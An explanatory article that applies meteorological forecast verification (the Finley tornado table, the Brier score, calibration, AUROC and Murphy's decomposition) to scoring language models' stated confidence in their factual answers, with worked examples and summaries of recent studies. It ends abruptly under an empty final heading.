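# Using weather forecast verification to measure how factually reliable language models are

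## What weather forecasters learned about scoring probabilities

Forecast verification is the practice of comparing forecasts with what then happened to measure how good the forecasts were. Meteorologists have argued about how to do it since the 1880s, and they have had plenty of data because a rain forecast can be checked within a day or so. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce something similar to a forecast when a user asks for both an answer to a factual question and the probability that the answer is right. Factual reliability includes both how often the answers are right and whether the probabilities help a reader find the wrong ones. Weather forecasters have long worked on the second kind of question.

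### Finley's tornadoes

In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, made tornado forecasts twice a day for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Working from surface weather maps, he declared conditions in each district favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. As Murphy recounts in *The Finley Affair* (1996), Finley treated these as forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" and checked them against reports of funnel clouds. Three months of forecasts came out like this:

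| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on the 28 hits and 2,680 correct negatives and wrong on the 72 false alarms and 23 misses, so his accuracy was (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 2,752 times out of 2,803, or 98.2% of the time.

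Yet Finley's forecasts were informative. A tornado followed 28% of his "tornado" forecasts and only 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts. Stephenson calculates in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (2000) that if Finley had made his 100 "tornado" forecasts at random, about two would have been hits, compared with the 28 he got. He still scored lower on accuracy than a rule of always forecasting "no tornado", which contains no information, because tornadoes are so rare that easy correct negatives dominate the score.

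The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen reasoned that if forecasts carry information, different forecasts should precede different weather. Murphy reproduces his comparison of two sets of temperature forecasts for Hamburg in the summer of 1883. Cold weather followed 50% of the month-ahead "warm" forecasts and 54% of the "cold" ones, so these forecasts barely distinguished cold weather from warm. For daily forecasts, the figures were 8% and 95%.

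### From yes or no to a percentage

Finley's forecast of "tornado" amounted to something like "a 28% chance of a tornado", but his table could not record probabilities. In 1890 a writer named Nichols, whom Murphy quotes, pointed out that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might be too low to justify an ordinary forecast of rain. Nichols also observed that words such as "probable" and "possible" already work as a crude scale of probability. Forecasts that use such words are hard to check, though. Wilson's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* gives "chance of rain" as an example of a forecast that nobody can verify until "chance" is defined.

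Historians long credited W. E. Cooke, who worked in Western Australia, with the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in weather forecasts, in 1906. *The early history of probability forecasts* (Murphy, 1998) reports that parts of the reasoning are older. The US National Weather Service began giving the public rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. According to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, the resulting body of evaluated probability forecasts is larger than any other field's.

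If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and it stays dry, you cannot tell from that one day whether the forecast was wrong. An evaluator can instead score a long run of forecasts, and the choice of score matters a great deal.

### The Brier score

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that forecasters who know how their employer will score them may start "playing the system" by forecasting whatever scores best instead of what they expect. This is called hedging, which here means reporting a probability other than one's belief because the score rewards it. Unlike hedging in everyday speech, it includes exaggerating certainty as well as sounding unsure. Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to hedge.

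The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. Brier's original version added the errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice the modern ones and run from 0 to 2.

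Now suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q and reports p. The score will be (1 − p)² if it rains and p² if it does not, so the forecaster expects

E = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

E = p² − 2pq + q

E = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The report p appears only in the squared term, which is smallest when p = q. The rest, q(1 − q), comes from the forecaster's own uncertainty, and no report can reduce it. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70%, 0.25 from reporting 50% and 0.30 from reporting 100%. A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's actual belief gives the best expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that every other report gives a worse expected score.

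Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper. One example is the absolute distance between the forecast p and the outcome y, without squaring it. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster benefits from exaggerating. Under a proper rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but the rule doesn't make those beliefs accurate.

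Finley's tornado forecasts score better when they are restated as probabilities. As Wilson notes, a yes/no forecast is a probability forecast that allows only 1 and 0. Scored that way, each of Finley's 95 errors counts as a full point, so his Brier score is 95/2,803, or 0.034, which is worse than the 0.018 he would get by never forecasting a tornado. If he had said "28%" wherever he said "tornado" and "0.9%" wherever he said "no tornado", his score would have been 0.0153, which is better than the 0.0179 he would get by quoting the overall tornado frequency, 1.8%, every time. Finley could not have known those percentages in advance, but because the maps and judgements are the same in both versions, the calculation shows that the problem was the yes/no format rather than his reading of the weather.

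### Climatology, calibration and telling cases apart

The constant 1.8% forecast is an example of climatology, a forecast that always gives the historical base rate, the share of past cases in which the event happened. Where it rains on three days in ten, the climatology forecast is a 30% chance of rain every day. Climatology is the usual no-skill reference in meteorology, and Brier recommended it to any forecaster who cannot tell one day from another. H. H. Clayton argued in 1889 that people ought to know the climate of the place they live in, so a forecast has value only for what it adds to that knowledge. Skill scores quantify this by measuring a forecast's improvement over a reference such as climatology.

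Three forecasters give the chance of rain for the same 100 days, 30 of which are rainy. The first gives the long-term average (climatology) every day. The second says 90% on 40 days, 24 of which are rainy, and 10% on the other 60, 6 of which are rainy. The third gives the same forecasts as the second, but says 60% instead of 90%.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
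| Climatology | 30% every day | 0.210 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Overconfident | 90% or 10% | 0.186 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Corrected | 60% or 10% | 0.150 | 0 | 0.79 |

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 60% of the days given a 60% chance of rain. An overconfident forecaster's high probabilities are too high, so it might rain on only 60% of the days given a 90% chance. In a series of 85 real rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained after only half of those that put the chance at 80% or more.

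Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the summary of calibration that machine-learning papers most often report. To compute it, an evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability, finds the absolute gap in each bin between the average probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases. With confidence and accuracy in place of forecast and rainfall, as in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), which uses ten equal bins, the formula is

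ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |accₖ − confₖ|

where nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, accₖ their accuracy and confₖ their average confidence. For the overconfident forecaster it comes to 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.12.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well a forecaster tells wet days from dry ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wet day had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen dry day, with ties counting half. Perfect sorting scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Only the order of the percentages affects the score, so the overconfident and the corrected forecasters tie at 0.79. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, treats AUROC as a measure of potential usefulness, noting that a biased forecast can still have a good ROC curve and that recalibration may be enough to improve the forecast.

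Climatology has a perfect ECE in the table, but it does not distinguish one day from another. Ranking the forecasters by ECE alone would put the overconfident one last, even though its forecasts, unlike climatology's, help separate rainy days from dry ones. The Brier score depends on both calibration and separation, and it places climatology last. In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into parts that measure the two separately.

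### Consistency, quality and value

All of these scores measure how well forecasts correspond to events. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, called it "quality" and argued that it is only one of three things people mean by a good forecast. The other two are consistency, which is the match between the forecast and the forecaster's own judgement, and value, which is the benefit people get from using the forecast to make decisions.

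A forecast can easily have high quality and almost no value. *Forecast verification* gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. Value also depends on who uses the forecast and how they respond to bad news, neither of which a table of hits and misses records. The Signal Corps stopped forecasting tornadoes in 1887 because its chief believed that the predictions would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes, according to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*.

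Proper scoring rules encourage consistency between what forecasters believe and what they announce, because they remove the reward for announcing something else. A forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely but announces "rain" is being inconsistent. Murphy called the habit of ignoring uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency", in a passage that Brown quotes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*. *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification* leaves consistency out, on the ground that outsiders have no access to a forecaster's judgement.

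With language models, outsiders have a little more evidence to work with, because they can ask the same question in several ways and compare the results. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports such a comparison for five small models from the Qwen2.5 family. Asked for a confidence from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. The researchers also offered the models a bet: one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one, and nothing for a pass. Answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a model that was 90% sure should always answer. The models passed in 27% of those high-confidence cases. Either the stated confidence or the choice misrepresents whatever judgement the models have, but the experiment doesn't show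 which.

### A model's answer as a forecast

The same scoring can be applied to language models. The forecast is the model's answer together with its stated confidence, and the observation is the grading of that answer. Instead of rain, the event being forecast is that a grader marks the answer correct, which is called the correctness event. The base rate is the share of the model's answers that are correct. Verbal confidence is the probability the model states for its own answer, either as a number or in words. Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Canberra and gives 95% confidence. The outcome is 1, so the answer adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 to the sum used to calculate the Brier score. If the model had said Sydney with the same confidence, the outcome would have been 0 and the answer would have added 0.9025.

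Unlike a weather forecaster, who cannot control whether it rains, a language model generates the answer on which it will be graded.

The usual statistics for factual reliability are accuracy and the hallucination rate, which is roughly the share of answers that assert something false. Like Finley's score, both only count right or wrong answers. Two models could each answer 1,000 questions and get 700 right, with the same number of false statements, but differ in how they assign confidence. The first gives 90% confidence for every answer. The second gives 95% for 600 answers, of which 570 are right, and 33% for the other 400, of which 130 are right. A user who checks only the second model's 400 doubtful answers will catch 270 of its 300 errors, while the first model's confidence figures don't show which answers to check. Accuracy scoring also favours guessing over admitting ignorance.

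Researchers have used parts of the meteorological method in different combinations over the past year or so. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asks models for a probability with each four-choice answer and scores it with the Brier score. Its baseline is 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always giving a probability of 25%. This baseline is easy to beat. A model that is right 90% of the time and gives 90% for every answer scores 0.09, even though its probabilities do not separate right answers from wrong ones. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses the base rate as its reference and calls it climatology. Its questions come from prediction markets and concern future events, so it is closer to weather forecasting than to fact-checking. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) applies Murphy's 1973 split to several kinds of self-assessment, including a model's rating of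 the effort a task takes. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) uses the split to compare verbal confidence with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It finds that the probe is better calibrated and better at separating correct reasoning from incorrect.

Ghosh and colleagues give the clearest example of the climatology problem. They tested models on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, and compared verbal confidence, after adjusting it for calibration, with how much ten sampled answers to the same question agreed. Verbal confidence had the better ECE, 0.037 against 0.070. But it had the worse Brier score, 0.171 against 0.147, because it mostly stayed near the base rate whether the answer was right or wrong. The largest of these models has seven billion parameters, so the figures are a poor guide to today's leading systems. The reversal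 follows from how the two scores are calculated, so it can occur in any model whose stated confidence stays close to its average accuracy.

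## Turn model answers into forecasts that can be checked

Before anyone can check a rain forecast, the forecaster has to specify how much rain counts, where it has to fall and by when. Before scoring a language model, an evaluator similarly has to decide what event the probability refers to, how to get the probability from the model, and who judges whether the event happened. Different choices can give the same model very different scores.

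### Who picks the event

An evaluator can ask a model to name the capital of Australia and then ask how likely its answer is to be correct. The event being forecast is that the answer is correct (the correctness event), so it depends partly on which answer the model gives. Alternatively, the evaluator can choose the event by writing a statement, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and asking for the probability that it is true.

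Scoring the model's own answers comes closest to what users need, which is to know whether to trust the answer they see. The drawback is that two models then forecast different events even on the same questions, because each forecasts whether its own answer is right. A model that gets 95% of its answers right and always assigns them 95% confidence has a Brier score of 0.0475, while one that gets 60% right and always assigns 60% scores 0.24. Neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, so the difference in scores comes entirely from accuracy.

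If the evaluator supplies the statements, every model judges the same ones, just as two forecasters can be compared on rain in the same city on the same days. The evaluator also sets the base rate, the share of statements that are true. But recognising a true statement is a different task from producing one. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, had Qwen3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model, generate ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions and judge each candidate separately. On just 592 of the questions, the answer the model was most likely to produce was also the one it rated most likely to be true.

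Showing a model a statement can also raise the model's confidence in it, which Wang and Stengel-Eskin call suggestibility. A model that has no information about Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the statement that he was born in 1980 and also 60% to the statement that he was born in 1990. In their trivia test, total confidence across rival answers was higher on average for questions the model got wrong. They correct for suggestibility by having the model rate several rival answers, or distractors, and dividing its confidence by the total whenever the total exceeds 100%. The two 60% ratings would each become 50%.

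*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports a similar check on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. The researchers asked six open models about each of the four options separately. The four confidences should have added up to 100%. When each option was presented as the model's own earlier answer, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. When the same options were presented as coming from the user, the average total was between 135% and 243%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was also more confident in answers attributed to itself, by 11 percentage points when it gave percentages and 22 when it chose from a worded scale.

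In the ordinary chat format, the six open models' stated percentages had Brier scores between 0.25 and 0.70. These are worse than the 0.1875 they would have scored by giving 25% to every option, which is the same baseline as in ConfidenceBench.

### Probabilities for settled facts

A probability can apply to a statement that is already true or false. A meteorologist can sensibly give a 70% chance that it rained last night in a town whose rain gauge has not reported yet, because the 70% describes what the meteorologist can infer from the available evidence. A language model can likewise give an 80% chance that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Murphy's idea of consistency, that a forecast should match the forecaster's judgement, allows for this, since *Forecast verification* describes that judgement as based on the forecaster's "knowledge base". Evaluators can check the calibration of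 such probabilities in the usual way.

Because the probability depends on the information, the same question can have different correct probabilities at different moments. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, separate the probability before a model starts reasoning from the probability after it has answered:

before: P(correct | question)

after: P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

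Models usually generate text with some randomness, so repeated attempts at one question can produce different answers. Before the model answers, the probability of success is the share of attempts that would be correct, which researchers can estimate by sampling. If six attempts in ten would be correct, 60% is a good forecast. Once the model has answered, the forecast is the probability that this particular answer is correct, and it should be much lower if the reasoning contains an obvious mistake.

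The objection does matter somewhat for interpreting scores. Nobody can look up tomorrow's weather, but most of the facts in a test set can be found with a single search. A poor score on them therefore reflects the model's shortcomings and doesn't measure how knowable the facts are.

### Where the probability comes from

The simplest way to get a forecast probability is to have the model state one. In Kale (2026), *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, the model answers the question and is then instructed to estimate the probability that its answer is correct and to output only "Confidence: X%".

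On a worded scale, the model chooses a phrase instead of giving a number. The scale in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) has ten steps, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%), and the prompt includes the ranges. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used seven steps, from "very low" to "very high", and spaced them evenly from 0 to 1. "Very high" therefore counts as 100%, so a model that chooses it for a wrong answer gets the worst possible Brier score, even though "very high" does not mean certain.

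Self-consistency, the agreement among repeated samples, does not require the model to state its confidence. The evaluator asks the same question several times and uses the share of answers that match the main one as the forecast probability. This requires a way to decide which answers match, and Wang and Stengel-Eskin used a small language model that compares meanings.

Evaluators can also use the model's token probabilities if they have access to them. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the sequence probability, which measures how likely the exact wording is. An answer with many equally good phrasings therefore gets a low probability, even if the model would give that answer every time in different words. P(True) avoids this problem. To compute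 it, the evaluator asks the model whether the answer is right, then divides the probability of the reply "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared these sources on two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Their method, DINCO, averages the distractor-corrected confidence with agreement among samples.

| Source of confidence | Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC |
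|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages for ten guesses | 0.341 | 0.604 | 0.338 | 0.632 |
| P(True) | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| Sequence probability | 0.149 | 0.819 | 0.263 | 0.800 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 |

Stated percentages have the worst AUROC for both models. The ranking of the other sources depends on the model, the questions and the measure, so a result for one source doesn't apply to another. A small test may not be enough to rank the sources. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared stated confidence, agreement and P(True) on 50 difficult science questions, and all the differences were within the margin of error.

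To use a probe, the evaluator needs access to the model's internal activations and must train the probe on answers already marked right or wrong. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained one on an eight-billion-parameter model built to forecast news events. The probe's ECE was 0.044, against 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Forecasts with a stated probability of 93% were right 70% of the time.

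The AUROC figures were almost identical, though, at 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was no better at picking out wrong forecasts, but its probabilities were better calibrated. That advantage is partly unfair, because the probe was trained on marked answers and the stated probabilities were not adjusted to fit them. In a separate test on mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues adjusted a different model's stated confidence to fit marked answers. The adjusted confidence had a slightly better ECE than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143, but the probe was better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

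### Why stated confidence runs high

Recent studies mostly find that models are overconfident, often by a wide margin. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), some models answered 16 to 29% of a set of ten-choice questions correctly, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat-trained models with three to nine billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

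The confidence scores models give also bunch together. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that the three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of all responses on the usual scale of 0 to 100. In its tests, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale of 0 to 20.

Training a model to be calibrated does not necessarily make it use a wider range of confidence values. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics problem from each of three small models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers also had high confidence. They call this starting distribution the confidence prior.

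They then trained one of the models with a reward that penalised miscalibration. This improved its ECE but not its AUROC. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Their explanation is that this kind of training adjusts each confidence value in proportion to how often the model already states it, so values the model almost never states barely change.

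In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced the inflated confidence of two models, each with three billion parameters, to a small set of internal components, mostly in the middle and later layers. They took questions that the models had answered wrongly with high confidence, replaced the wrong answer in the conversation with the correct one, and kept the cases in which the stated confidence fell sharply. They found the components by comparing the models' internal activity with the wrong and the right answer in place.

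Adjusting those components while the model stated its confidence cut one model's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 on a set of factual questions. It cut the other model's ECE from 0.570 to 0.018, with a Brier score of 0.161. A different adjustment left the ECE higher, at 0.063, but gave a better Brier score of 0.146. The adjustment with the lowest ECE therefore probably reduced the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

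The experiment is good evidence that something other than the likelihood of being right raises the confidence these models state. It included only small models, and larger ones may work differently.

### Wording and timing

The format of the request can matter as much as the model. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes a test of a model in situations that called for uncertainty. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it gave a number.

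A model's stated confidence changes more when the request for confidence is reworded than when the request for an answer is. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how stable stated confidence is under rewording and reports an average of 0.986 when the answer prompt varied and 0.913 when the confidence prompt varied. Stated confidence also varies without rewording. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.63 between two ratings of the same question and answer, so a single rating per answer includes some noise.

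Kale tested the effect of timing by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before they attempted a question and again after they had answered it. These are the results for factual recall and mathematics:

| Model and subject | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, factual recall | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
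| Claude Sonnet 4.6, factual recall | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

The changes for factual recall are no larger than the variation between runs. The large change is in mathematics, where Claude's AUROC rose from chance level to 0.79. This makes sense if working through a problem exposes possible mistakes, while recalling a fact adds little information beyond the question. On logic questions, however, Claude's AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70.

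The ECE figures need care because Kale chose questions so that right and wrong answers each made up no more than 65% of a test set. Suppose a model is right on 90% of ordinary questions and says 90% every time. If an evaluator removes correct answers until only 65% of the remaining answers are right, this perfectly calibrated model looks 25 points overconfident. A meteorologist who threw out most of the dry days before checking rain forecasts would have the same problem. The AUROC comparison is safer because AUROC does not depend on the mix of right and wrong answers in this way.

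Reasoning doesn't always change stated confidence. Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model answer with its reasoning left blank, and compared the results with its normal answers. The model's average confidence on each question was nearly the same either way, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test set. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

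Finlay and colleagues trained models to state their confidence and found that reasoning mattered more in mathematics. A 30-billion-parameter model trained to state its confidence only before reasoning had an ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.508, so it behaved much like climatology. A version trained to state its confidence both before and after reasoning had an ECE of 0.022 and an AUROC of 0.797 for the later estimate.

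An evaluator who wants to know whether a user can trust a given answer should score the confidence the model states after answering. Confidence stated beforehand is useful for deciding whether to give the model the question at all, and it costs less to obtain because the model doesn't have to write an answer first. According to Kale, asking afterwards costs 2.3 to 2.5 times as much.

### Errors in the grading

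All of these scores use a grader's verdict as the outcome, and graders make mistakes. Suppose a grader misjudges 3% of correct answers and 3% of wrong ones. A model gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence, and 950 of them are correct. On average, the grader marks 921.5 of the correct answers and 1.5 of the wrong ones as correct. The model's graded accuracy is then 92.3%, so it looks overconfident even though its stated confidence matches its true accuracy.

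In general, if a share q of the answers is truly correct and the grader's error rate is e, the share marked correct is

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = q + e(1 − 2q)

The errors pull measured accuracy towards 50%. Answers that are correct 5% of the time are measured as correct 7.7% of the time, while the figure for answers that are correct 50% of the time doesn't change. The result looks the same as if the model's probabilities were too extreme.

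The grader's errors worsen the Brier score more than a 3% error rate might suggest. Honest 95% forecasts should score 0.0475, but with this grader they score about 0.072. The model would score slightly better by saying 92.3%, because the Brier score rewards it for predicting the grader's verdict rather than the truth. In this example, 28.5 of the 77 answers that the grader marks wrong are actually right, and that share grows as models improve.

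Graders often make one kind of error, either rejecting correct answers or accepting wrong ones, more than the other. A program that looks for an exact match with the reference answer tends to reject correct answers that are worded differently. In an example from Sarfati and colleagues, the reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and the model writes "the FBI". Many researchers therefore use another language model as the grader, which handles paraphrase better but also makes errors.

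Meteorologists also have to check forecasts against imperfect data, because gauges can be faulty and observations patchy. *Forecast verification* states that "most of the time we ignore the errors in the observational data", which is acceptable when those errors are much smaller than the errors in the forecasts. A 3% grading error is too large to ignore when the model is wrong only 5% of the time.

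If the evaluator knows the error rates, it is possible to correct for them. Let r₀ be the chance that the grader marks a wrong answer correct and r₁ the chance that it marks a correct answer wrong. Then

true accuracy = (graded accuracy − r₀) / (1 − r₀ − r₁)

In the example this gives (0.923 − 0.03) / 0.94 = 0.95, the correct value. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that estimating r₀ and r₁ requires a sample of answers that people have marked. The sample has to resemble the test, because *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that a grader's error rate may vary with the difficulty of the question. It also has to be reasonably large. If people check 200 answers and find six grading errors, the true error rate could be from about 1% to 6%.

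In 2017, Ferro published a version of the Brier score for meteorology that corrects for observation errors. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) explains its main limitation, which is that it assumes these errors are independent of the forecast, given the true outcome. If the error rates depend on the forecast, a modified correction still gives the right score on average, but the score is no longer proper.

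This could easily happen with language models. A grader that has learned the same errors as the tested model would tend to mark that model's high-confidence wrong answers as correct, hiding the overconfidence the test is meant to find. Using a grader from a different developer may help, but only checking the grades by hand can show whether it does.

### What to fix before testing

The evaluator also has to extract the confidence from the model's text, and this sometimes fails. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports extracting a stated confidence for only three of 50 competition mathematics problems. Finlay and colleagues discarded malformed responses before computing their scores. If a model produces more malformed responses on hard questions, discarding them makes it look better than it is.

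Even a simple rule for extracting a model's confidence can give the wrong number. Kale took the first valid percentage in the response, so a model that wrote "there is a 10% chance that I am wrong, so 90%" would get a confidence of 10% instead of 90%.

There is no agreed protocol for these choices. An evaluator who makes them after seeing the results can pick whichever version flatters or embarrasses the model, so it is best to write them down in advance:

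- Questions: where they come from, how many there are, and whether the model supplies the answers or judges statements written for it. Do not add or drop questions according to whether the model got them right. Refusals and answers that make several claims need rules of their own.
- Prompt: the exact wording of the requests for the answer and for the confidence, the scale, whether the confidence comes before or after the answer, and whose answer the prompt says it is. Record the model version, the randomness setting and the number of samples per question as well.
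- Grader: the reference answers, the matching rule or the grading model and its prompt, and the number of verdicts that people will check by hand, including some at each level of confidence.
- Parsing rule: which part of the response counts as the confidence, how worded answers translate into numbers, and what happens when there is no readable confidence. Report how often that happens alongside the score.

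## Split the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A model can get a poor Brier score because its percentages are too high, or because they barely differ between right answers and wrong ones. It can also get one because it answers about half of the questions correctly, which makes the outcome hard to predict. Murphy's 1973 identity separates these causes:

BS = REL − RES + UNC

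The reliability term (REL) measures miscalibration. The resolution term (RES) measures how much accuracy differs between groups of answers with different stated probabilities. The uncertainty term (UNC) depends only on the base rate.

### Deriving the identity

Murphy's derivation was long and used quadratic equations and geometry, according to Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out a shorter derivation step by step, which needs only some rearranging.

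Start by grouping the answers that share a stated probability. Group k contains a share wₖ of all the answers, its stated probability is pₖ, and a share oₖ of its answers are right. Each right answer has a squared error of (1 − pₖ)² and each wrong one has pₖ², so the average for the group is

oₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − oₖ)pₖ² = (pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ)

This is the same algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper, with the observed share oₖ in place of the forecaster's belief. Averaging over all the groups gives

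BS = Σ wₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² + Σ wₖoₖ(1 − oₖ)

The sum of squared gaps between pₖ and oₖ is REL. The other sum is the variance of outcomes within the groups, which is zero only if the answers in each group are all right or all wrong. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) don't split this second sum any further and call it the refinement score.

Murphy went one step further and compared each group with the overall base rate, ō. Since ō is the weighted average of the group accuracies, the usual rule for variances gives

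Σ wₖoₖ² = ō² + Σ wₖ(oₖ − ō)²

and therefore

Σ wₖoₖ(1 − oₖ) = ō(1 − ō) − Σ wₖ(oₖ − ō)²

Substituting this into the Brier score gives the three terms:

REL = Σ wₖ(pₖ − oₖ)²

RES = Σ wₖ(oₖ − ō)²

UNC = ō(1 − ō)

REL is zero when every group's accuracy matches its stated probability. RES is zero when all the groups are equally accurate. It has a minus sign because a higher value improves the score. RES can't exceed UNC, and it equals UNC only if the answers in each group are all correct or all incorrect.

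UNC is largest, at 0.25, when half of the answers are right, and falls to 0.09 when either 90% or 10% are right. For weather forecasts, Zhu and Ebert write that this term "has nothing to do with forecast quality", because it describes the climate. But a language model's UNC depends on how accurate the model is. If training raises its accuracy from 60% to 90%, UNC drops from 0.24 to 0.09 and its Brier score probably improves, even if its confidence is no more informative than before. The highest possible RES also drops, so comparing RES between models of very different accuracy is misleading.

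Merkle and Hartman (2018) point out in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that if two forecasters have the same Brier score, one cannot beat the other on both calibration and resolution. This holds for people forecasting the same events, but it can fail for two language models answering the same questions, because their uncertainty (UNC) terms can differ.

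### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 600 right. Model A gives 60% confidence every time. Model B gives 90% for 500 answers, of which 425 (85%) are right, and 50% for the other 500, of which 175 (35%) are right. For Model B,

REL = 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.85)² + 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.35)² = 0.0125

RES = 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.60)² + 0.5 × (0.35 − 0.60)² = 0.0625

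BS = 0.0125 − 0.0625 + 0.24 = 0.19

The last column of the table shows Model B after recalibration, which here means replacing each stated probability with the accuracy observed for it, so 90% becomes 85% and 50% becomes 35%.

| | Model A | Model B | Model B, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| REL | 0 | 0.0125 | 0 |
| RES | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| UNC | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.1775 |
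| ECE | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Model A has a perfect ECE, better than Model B's, but only Model B's confidence scores help identify which answers are likely to be wrong. The 500 answers to which Model B assigned 50% confidence include 325 of its 400 errors, while a random 500 of Model A's answers would include about 200 errors.

ECE and REL use the same gaps between confidence and accuracy, but ECE takes their absolute values and REL squares them. ECE has no term corresponding to RES.

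### Why a low ECE can mean little

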